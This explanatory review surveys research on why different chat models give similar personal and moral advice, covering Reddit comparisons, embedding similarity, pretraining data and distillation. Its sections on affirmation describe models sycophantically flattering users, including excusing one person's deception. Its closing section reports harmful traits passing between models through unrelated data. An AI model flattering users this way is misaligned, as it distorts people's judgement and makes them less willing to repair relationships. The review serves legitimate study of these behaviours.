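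The models responded in a similar manner even though they often read the posts differently. When Van Nuenen had the four models sort every post into one of 70 kinds of problem, all four chose the same kind for only 17.8% of posts. In one post, a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups said her boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family. GPT-4.1-nano labelled this a boundary violation, while the other three chose unequal effort, family disapproval and family conflict. Full agreement is unlikely with 70 categories, some of them close in meaning, but the labels also differed in whether they implied that someone was doing harm.

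All four models chose a harm-related category for 891 posts. On those posts, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. On posts where no model chose a harm category, the models' ratio was 0.28. The models gave somewhat more direct advice when they recognised harm, but most of the gap between them and the commenters remained, so uncertainty about the problem cannot be the main reason for the gap.

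DeepSeek was the most direct of the four, with a leave ratio twice Ministral's. One woman described a boyfriend who expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his flat, and who told her he could simply hire a chef. DeepSeek's reply ended by telling her to run. GPT-4.1-nano's reply leaned towards the same verdict, but it set out the same problems in seven numbered sections and raised the possibility of reconsidering the relationship only at the end.

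Van Nuenen also asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between models and commenters narrowed by 48% for hedging and by 38% for leave words, but it grew by 77% for the balance of action and validation. DeepSeek could write a convincing imitation, telling one man in capital letters to dump his girlfriend, but GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. DeepSeek's gentler manner is a default that an instruction can change. GPT-4.1-nano may have a stronger default, or it may be unable to imitate the commenters much better.

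Counting words is crude. For example, "communicate" counts as a stay word even in advice to communicate that the relationship is over. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In the 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they always agreed on which reply favoured it more. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence of the direction of a difference, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

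### Affirming the person

Telling someone that they acted well can do more damage than comforting them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters people too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models affirmed what a person had done or was planning to do, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

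In response to general requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39% of replies, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 "Am I the Asshole" posts, where the human rate was 0% because the posts were selected from those in which readers had blamed the writer. In a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms, the models affirmed 47% of the actions.

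The paper's headline claim, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to combine the first two comparisons. If so, the 49% must be percentage points, because a rise from 39% to 87% is an increase of more than 100%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Models can affirm users indirectly. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the models rarely wrote outright that someone was right and tended to use neutral, academic language. For example, one person had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model described this as unconventional but apparently motivated by a wish to understand the relationship beyond money.

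Cheng and colleagues then tested how affirmation affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the writer, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to affirm or challenge them.

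After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve things or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Across the experiments, participants still rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more likely to say they would return to that adviser. According to Stanford, people rated affirming and challenging models as equally objective.

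In one of the experiments, some participants read a warm, human-sounding reply and others read a neutral, machine-like one with the same message. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Approval changed their judgement whether or not it came with warmth. The Healer category does not separate warmth from approval, because a reply can be gentle and still tell someone that they treated their mother badly.

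The experiments measured intentions right after a reply or conversation and compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because readers often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from affirming people and how much from challenging them.

### How one manner can produce different verdicts

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests separately for several forms of affirmation. On 3,027 general questions, the 11 models tested offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of people's replies. They gave indirect guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the person's description of the situation without challenge in 88%, compared with 60%.

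In the fourth test, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit conflicts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. They then asked the models to judge both versions. In 48% of conflicts, the models found the narrator not at fault in both versions.

Something similar could happen in the family with the job offer. The person might ask whether it would be wrong to go, while their sister asks in a separate conversation whether she is wrong to want them to stay. A model that reassures whoever is asking will tell each of them that they have done nothing wrong. It treats them both the same way, but it supports leaving in one conversation and staying in the other.

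Models can also be alike in reassuring people but differ in how often they clear them of blame. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models using an earlier version of the tests. On general questions, all eight validated people's feelings significantly more often than human advisers did. But of the writers whom Reddit had blamed, the most lenient model cleared 65% and the strictest 18%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 47% of the posts.

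Newer models still differ. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the ELEPHANT tests on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used both the consumer apps and the API, the interface through which developers send requests to a model. The percentages below pool all four tests, on conflicts from "Am I the Asshole":

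| Share of sycophantic results | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |

Three of the four models scored higher on affirmation in the app than through the API. Studies of advice usually use the API, so they may underestimate how much affirmation most people receive. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps caused the difference, but one possibility is the companies' hidden instructions to the model.

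DeepSeek changed most between the API and the app on the test that pairs the two sides of a conflict. It cleared both sides in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43.0% in the app. How a person reaches a model can therefore affect its verdicts as much as the choice of company does. The verdicts in the apps were fairly stable, with three separate attempts giving the same result for 91.4% of the pairs.

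Models also share a style of moral argument. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 replies from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including the stolen drug, the runaway trolley and the lifeboat. A language model assigned each reply to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Stage 1 reasoning is based on avoiding punishment, stage 4 on following society's rules, and stages 5 and 6 on abstract principles such as human rights.

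About 86% of the models' replies fell into stages 5 and 6, while roughly 20% of people reason at those stages. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a theft of food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference.

The comparison with people is rough, since anyone who writes a formal answer to a textbook dilemma is likely to mention principles. Still, the 13 models justified their answers in much the same terms. Those terms don't determine which option a model chooses. Kasat and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage arguments for choices more typical of lower stages.

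### Is Reddit a fair standard?

Upvoted comments are a doubtful standard of good advice. Readers may reward a comment because it is confident, funny or cruel, and they have heard only one side of the story. A commenter who tells someone to leave their partner usually doesn't know whether that person has money or anywhere to go. Van Nuenen chose the relationship forum because voting there favours blunt, certain advice, and expects that friends and relatives would usually be less extreme. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of a small chat model to imitate human advice, but people with experience of giving advice preferred the original model's replies.

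This is a serious objection to treating every difference from Reddit as a fault in the models. Someone who wants help with the decision about their ailing mother may be better off without the harshness that the models leave out. It is a weaker objection to the finding that the models resemble one another, because their high shares of Healer replies and their preference for validating phrases would be the same without the human comments.

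For part of the evidence on affirmation, Cheng and colleagues also obtained similar results when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with the judgements of paid online workers. The test that presents both sides of a conflict does not require researchers to decide who was right at all. A model with firm but unusual moral views should still favour the same party whichever of them tells the story.

Even that test has a weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the second version of each conflict, and a retelling from the other side may leave out or soften what made that person look guilty. A careful person who read only one version at a time might also sometimes clear both parties. The 48% rate is therefore not a direct count of contradictions. Comparing it with people's answers to the same pairs of stories would show how much of it is specific to models.

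## How much agreement would appear without a shared cause?

Some agreement between chat models would appear even if nothing in their training had pushed them towards the same advice. Some ways of comparing replies overstate their similarity, and some dilemmas have an answer that almost any sensible adviser would give. These two explanations account for most of the measured similarity in text and much of the agreement on easy dilemmas. They do not explain why different models lean the same way on dilemmas that divide people, or why their advice draws on a narrower range of values than people's advice does.

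### Why replies to the same request look alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models resemble one another. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chat model. For their main test, they picked 100 of these and gathered 50 replies to each request from each of more than 70 models. More than half of the collected requests asked for creative writing, so the study is only indirect evidence about personal advice.

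To compare the replies, they used an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Replies from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Replies from a single model were usually closer, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

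Most of the difference between 0.8 and 0.1 comes from the request itself. Suppose one adviser tells the person with the job offer to leave and another tells them to stay. Both replies will be in English, and both will discuss the mother's illness, the five-hour distance and the new salary. An embedding model would probably score them as very similar even though they give opposite advice.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect using replies from 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. For 50 requests they grouped the replies by embedding, and for 15 they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each reply.

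| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |

Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make replies more varied. That rate is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

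This result is weaker evidence that different models agree than it may seem. The 61% refers to pairs of replies from the same model, so it mainly measures how consistent each model is with itself. The stricter comparison also leaves out every pair that shared an idea, so any group of writers who sometimes have the same idea, including people, would exceed it.

The models did produce similar ideas. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 more recent models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and they might choose it as often as the models do. The researchers tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

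### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline. The researchers used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with written replies from about three volunteers, and gave the same requests to 23 models with publicly available weights. Their main embedding model was the one Jiang and colleagues had used.

| Pairs of replies to the same request | Average similarity |
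|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.11. Two people's replies to the same request score about 0.55 higher than that, and two models' replies about 0.64 higher. By this rough calculation, which combines two sets of requests, about 85% of the apparent similarity between models would also appear between human writers.

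Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. Part of the remaining difference may come from length, because the models' replies were about four times as long as the volunteers'. When Davey and colleagues cut every reply to 500 characters, the similarity within each model hardly changed, but they did not repeat this check for pairs of different models.

Numerical answers avoid the problems of length and style, so shared phrasing cannot explain why they agree. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people. One question was how many hours a 12-year-old can be left at home alone, and another was how many dating partners a divorced parent can introduce to a 10-year-old in a year. The models' answers often fell within the range of people's answers but varied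 less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The questions gave no details about any particular family, which may have encouraged standard answers.

### Fixed options, AI judges and remembered posts

Many studies of verdicts make models choose from the same short list of labels. This can create agreement, because a model that would otherwise have hedged must pick one.

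Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how models respond without a fixed list of verdicts. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 a sample of "Am I the Asshole" posts, once with the usual instructions and once with none. A language model then sorted the free replies into the same verdicts. Without the list, the share of replies that blamed the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. Someone who simply describes a quarrel to a chat model is therefore much less likely to be told they were wrong than the studies with fixed lists suggest.

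Fixed lists can also hide agreement. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and models chose among a dilemma's two original options, a compromise, and an alternative that reframed the problem. Models matched people much more often when people chose one of the added options than when they chose an original one, mainly because both favoured compromises. In the job offer example, if every model preferred to ask the employer for a later start date, a study that allowed only "leave" or "stay" would miss that agreement.

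Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the model that sorted the free replies agreed with two human annotators on 47.5% and 55.9% of 59 replies, while the annotators agreed with each other on 67.8%. The judge also chose "no verdict" far more often than they did. The fall in blame for the writer is more reliable, because the judge agreed well with the annotators on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the writer at all.

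A judge that misses differences between replies will make models look too similar, and adding more judges may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. Their kappas were 0.755 to 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the labels human experts had settled on. Taking the models' consensus label did not help, as its kappa with the experts' labels was 0.568. Kumar and colleagues found that models used a narrower range of advisory approaches than people whichever judge scored the replies, but their judges could all have made the same mistake. The word counts in van Nuenen's study of relationship advice point to a shared manner without relying on a model's judgement.

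Models' training data may also include some of the forum posts, along with the comments that judged them. Two models that had both memorized Reddit's verdict would agree without weighing the dilemma. This is a real risk for older posts, such as those that Cheng and colleagues took from existing datasets. But the models in that study often affirmed writers whom readers had blamed, which would be unlikely if they were mostly repeating the verdicts.

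Memorization may raise agreement in some studies, but models also agree on posts they are unlikely to have been trained on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of these posts, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62.

### How rewording changes verdicts

Even on new posts, agreement could depend on the exact words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways that kept the central conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the conflict. For some posts, the researchers also ran a version that changed the instructions and left the story as it was.

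| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| Minor detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| Sentence added to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from 100 posts chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. This sample has more difficult cases than usual, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on typical posts. Errors by the judge also inflate the 55%.

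Changing minor details altered a model's verdict no more often than asking the same question again. Retelling the story changed 24% of verdicts, almost as many as switching to another company's model would. Pairs of different models disagreed on about 29% of the original posts on average.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, describing him as paternalistic or judgmental.

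Several models changed their verdict in the same direction here, so they could agree with each other both before and after the edit while reversing their answer to the man. Rewording often changes which verdict the models share without making them disagree. Across all the rewritten posts, agreement between models rose by 0.6 percentage points on average. It rose by 3 points when the story stayed in the first person but lost its references to Reddit, which suggests that the forum's familiar format was not what made the models agree.

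Changing the request can make each model's replies more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model to avoid the one most language models would choose. Among replies with a clear main idea, the most effective versions reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34%. But the share of replies with no clear main idea roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Differences between models grew less than the variety within each model, and on one measure they did not grow at all. Asking for unusual advice may therefore make each model's reply less typical without making different models' replies more independent of each other.

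### When the answer is obvious

Models could also give the same advice because the dilemma itself strongly favours one option. If the new job paid less than the old one and the mother needed help every night, almost any friend would advise staying. Models could all advise staying too, without sharing a bias.

If this is the main reason models agree, they should agree more on dilemmas where people agree more. Suppose a share q of people would recommend "leave" and each model answers like a person picked at random. Two models would then give the same advice in q² + (1 − q)² of cases, which is 82% when q is 0.9 and 50% when q is 0.5.

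Models could agree more often than this without sharing a bias. If each model gives the verdict it predicts most people would support, two models may nearly always agree on a dilemma that splits people 60 to 40. But when people are evenly split, there is no majority to predict. If the models still favor the same verdict, something else must be causing the agreement.

Several findings fit the prediction. The models' votes on Reddit quarrels correlated with the commenters' votes, and leading models agreed about as often as people did on short moral questions with fairly clear answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When one of these models rechecked its view of a dilemma, the others did the same 85% of the time. Agreement between models was 24.6% on dilemmas that prompted a lot of rechecking, compared with 81.7% on those that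 prompted little. The rechecking results are indirect support, because they show which dilemmas are hard for models, not which ones divide people.

An obvious answer helps explain why models give the same verdict, but it explains less about why they give the same reasons. When Machidon and colleagues asked about excuses, the principles selected by two models had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.27 for two people. Both groups mostly agreed on the verdicts. The difference was much smaller for questions about fairness, where each rater chose a single reason. Two models chose the same reason in 76% of cases, and two people did so in 73%.

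An obvious answer also cannot explain advice that differs from what most people recommend. Even on the relationship posts where commenters most clearly favoured leaving, models used language about leaving far less than commenters did.

### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It compares ten models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole", averaging about 32 human judgements each. To reduce the influence of memorised posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell every post and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum.

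Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour either acceptable or unacceptable. For each dilemma, the researchers calculated

Δ = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of model verdicts that were "acceptable"|.

Δ is 0 when a model's verdicts split in the same proportions as people's. If people are evenly split and the model always gives the same verdict, Δ is 0.5.

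Models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas, Δ rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. Chance explains only a small part of that gap. With 32 judgements on each side, even a model that imitated people perfectly would have an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma.

Russo and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of all ten models. The pooled gap was about 0.30, nearly as large as the gap for OpenAI's models alone. If the models had leaned in different directions on each dilemma, their verdicts would largely have cancelled out, and the pooled share would have been close to that of people. The models must therefore often have leaned the same way on dilemmas where people were evenly split.

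A gap of 0.34 from an even split means a model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. Two such models that lean the same way would agree in about 73% of cases (0.84² + 0.16²), compared with 50% for two people picked at random.

The models may sometimes have detected a slight majority, since the most divided group included splits of up to 60 to 40. But even the best-performing models often gave a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable", which looks more like a shared default than a careful estimate of opinion. This default could also explain part of the good match on clear dilemmas. Most judgements in the original collection cleared the writer, so a model that nearly always answered "acceptable" would often have matched a clear majority.

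The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Another model identified the values in each explanation, and the researchers grouped them into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, which differed mainly in how often they mentioned each value. Autonomy, for example, accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference is expected, because the same ten models answered repeatedly while each dilemma attracted many different commenters.

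The models can go beyond this narrow range when prompted to consider different values. Russo and colleagues gave them sets of values drawn from those that people had cited on similar topics, and asked them to judge the dilemmas again. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The models could then argue for either verdict, whereas they had tended to favour one without the prompt.

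### The agreement that still needs a cause

Models may agree on easy dilemmas simply because the dilemmas are easy, and their replies get high embedding scores mostly because they answer the same request. A shared cause is needed to explain what models do by default when a dilemma has several good answers. If ten friends would split evenly over the job offer, there is no obvious reason for ten models to lean the same way, and even less reason for them to justify their advice with the same few values and reassure the person in much the same way. It is uncertain how strongly current models lean the same way, because the ten models that Russo and colleagues tested are now several generations old and could answer only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The evidence that models treat people similarly is more recent and covers replies in ordinary prose, so it is the stronger reason to look for a cause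 in how developers train the models.

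## Could shared training text explain the agreement?

Training on the same text can give different companies' models the same mild preference about a dilemma. But human writing alone should not make a model give the same advice nearly every time, because people's advice varies and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce that variety. Text written by other chat models could do more to make advice uniform. Developers train on a great deal of it, though most documented cases involve mathematics, code and factual questions rather than personal advice.

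### What models read in common

Few companies reveal what they train on, so outsiders cannot measure how much text GPT and Claude share. *OLMo* (2024) points out that developers often withhold the pretraining data even of models whose weights anyone can download. One exception is Olmo 3, whose technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the sources of its pretraining text and describes them as largely the same types that other open models use.

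The main pretraining text contains 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. About 76% comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code. Most of the rest is mathematics. The web pages date from before 2025, and the developers kept only those in English.

Two companies that start from Common Crawl can end up with different advice in their training text. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicate pages, so a column reprinted on a hundred sites counts only once, though the same opinion written by a hundred people in their own words still counts a hundred times. They also raised the share of science and software, which reduced the share of everything else. They then trained a classifier to rate the quality of text and repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times.

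The classifier learned what good text looks like from four collections of examples. One holds answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the other three consist mostly of text from chat models or conversations with them. This filter may well favour patient, orderly explanation over the blunt comments of a relationship forum. Other developers who filter the same way would then narrow their text in the same direction, even if they started with different pages.

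### Why copying people would preserve variety

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

Suppose that people in the training text answer messages like the one about the job and the mother with "leave" 60% of the time and "stay" 40% of the time. If the model gives "leave" a probability of q, its average penalty is

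L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is smallest at q = 0.6, where its derivative, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), equals zero, so the model does best by matching the proportions in the text. The penalty there is about 0.67, compared with 1.85 for a model that gave "leave" a probability of 0.99, because that model would be penalized heavily whenever the answer was "stay".

A model that copied people faithfully would therefore tell this person to stay about four times in ten, and two such models would agree no more often than two commenters do. On dilemmas that split people evenly, such a model would give each verdict half the time. The OpenAI models that Russo and colleagues tested strongly favoured one verdict on these dilemmas, so something besides copying must have strengthened their preference.

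One possible cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, a 60% preference stays at 60% when T is 1, rises to 69% when T is 0.5, and approaches 100% as T approaches zero. If every company's training text slightly favoured "leave", and every company set the temperature close to zero, the models would agree almost all the time. The text would explain which option they chose, but not why they agreed so often. Post-training can strengthen a preference in much the same way.

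The model's reply also depends on who seems to be writing. Its training text probably doesn't include this person's exact message, so it relies on similar passages, and a message like this gets blunt replies on a forum and gentle ones in an advice column. A polite exchange with an assistant looks more like the column, so a chat model might reproduce the narrower range of professional advisers quite faithfully. This makes shared text a better explanation, but only for models that have already learned to write as assistants. Base models have not, and they reassure people less often than the chat models built from them.

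### Experiments that changed the text

Researchers can test whether pretraining text affects values by changing the text and keeping the rest of training the same. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's text. They picked about 10% of the documents, with equal amounts of harmful and harmless text. Another model, Qwen 3.5, wrote a short first-person comment on each one, judging it by a written constitution. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text.

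The researchers trained several models with 3 billion weights each. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and one not at all. Another was also trained without the comments and learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

The test used dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, the system discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug relied on fabricated results, and must either report this or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. The researchers ranked 16 values by how strongly each model's choices favoured them. Truthfulness and justice came first for models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while the choices of all the other models favoured learning and creativity. Training on the comments throughout pretraining also reduced the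 rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining.

Even a small amount of pretraining text can thus change which values a model favours after post-training, so overlapping text could in principle give different companies' models a similar ranking. But the comments, unlike web pages, all expressed one consistent set of values. Ignoring the harmful documents, about 5.5% of the text, still left learning and creativity ranked highest. Ordinary differences between two companies' web text may therefore have much less effect than the comments did.

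The effect also depended on later training, because the comments reduced risky choices only when the SFT replies expressed the same values. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the comments did not change the ranking of values. Minder and colleagues measured the probabilities that each model gave to two fixed options, so the result may not apply to several paragraphs of advice about a job and an ailing mother.

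Studies disagree about when the text matters most. The model trained on the comments only in the final stage had exactly the same comments as one of the other models, but its values did not change. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, extra text that portrayed AI positively produced most of its benefit when added in the last 10% of pretraining, and the improvement lasted through SFT and DPO. The studies measured different things, and Minder and colleagues also found that late comments were enough to make a model resist harmful requests. If late text matters for advice, overlap in the small, carefully chosen collections that companies use at the end could be more important than overlap in their web crawls.

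*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations separated moral language from social convention before post-training, and that post-training changed this structure differently in different model families. Models may therefore get a shared understanding of morality from pretraining and still make different choices.

Models' choices did differ in *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), which made them choose between a local custom and a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest could wait for the host or start eating while the food was hot. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral almost always chose the custom, and DeepSeek and Qwen usually did.

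Borah and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions. Post-training moved Llama strongly, and Qwen slightly, towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards custom. Anything these models had learned in common from the web did not lead them to a common verdict after post-training.

### The same dilemma in 13 languages

If models repeat the advice that people write, their advice should depend on the language of the question, because people who write in Korean, Arabic or Spanish do not all give the same advice as people who write in English. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 English questions about work, friends, relationships and family into 12 other languages and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

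In one task, each model chose among three kinds of action. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority. Redirection meant a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise, and disengagement meant stepping back. The researchers also asked the models to answer the original English questions as if they were native speakers of each language.

| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
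|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In another language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The models recommended confrontation 5.3 percentage points less often in the other languages, as the shared-text explanation predicts. Asking a model to answer as a native speaker reduced the rate by only 1.8 points, so the language of the question had an effect beyond leading the model to imitate how speakers of that language behave.

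Still, the change was small. Redirection ranked first and disengagement last whichever way the researchers asked. Changes in as few as about 6% of the answers could explain the difference in overall rates, although more answers may have changed in directions that cancelled out. The rates are also averages across 12 languages, and results may differ between languages.

A small change does not rule out shared text as the cause. English probably dominates the training text of most of these models, and they may apply what they learned from English advice when they answer in Korean. Post-training that teaches a model to advise everyone in the same way would also produce a small change. The experiment may also understate the effect of language, because the final instruction to choose an action was always in English.

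In most of the 12 languages, the models recommended confrontation less often than they did when answering in English as a native speaker. Translation errors could have produced some of this difference, but its direction stayed the same in each language when Won and Hu kept only the most accurate translations. The questions came from an English-language forum, so they may leave out dilemmas that are common elsewhere. Still, Davey and colleagues' comparison of models with people showed that uniform replies also occur in other languages.

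### Models that train on other models' writing

A model can also learn from another model's replies, through deliberate distillation, a shared dataset or a web page that a chat model wrote. The same training objective that leads a model to copy a 60 to 40 split among people also leads it to copy a 95 to 5 split in another model's replies. If the first model's advice has already become uniform, the second model's advice will be uniform too.

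This kind of text now enters training well before post-training. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, about 58% of which came from sources labelled synthetic. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote mathematical web pages. The collection also included worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. An Olmo base model has therefore been trained on text from several companies' chat models, though mostly on school subjects and programming. The Reddit discussions came from academic forums, not forums about relationships.

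Web crawls also add text from chat models unintentionally. Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it must include some pages that chat models wrote. The quality filter may even keep these pages at a higher rate than others, because it was trained partly on chat models' replies.

The largest public survey of distillation between companies is a Reuters review, from November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. According to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of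 Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation of American models the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is also common outside China and is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

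For personal advice, the content of the training examples matters more than their number. A Qwen model trained on 10,750 solutions to difficult problems would probably write more like o1 when solving problems, but it might learn nothing about when to leave a partner, unless traits can pass between models through unrelated text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In some conditions, a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree and had it produce numbers, then trained a "student" copy on those numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student then named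 the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on computer code from the teacher also passed on traits, and training on numbers from a teacher that behaved harmfully made the student behave harmfully too.

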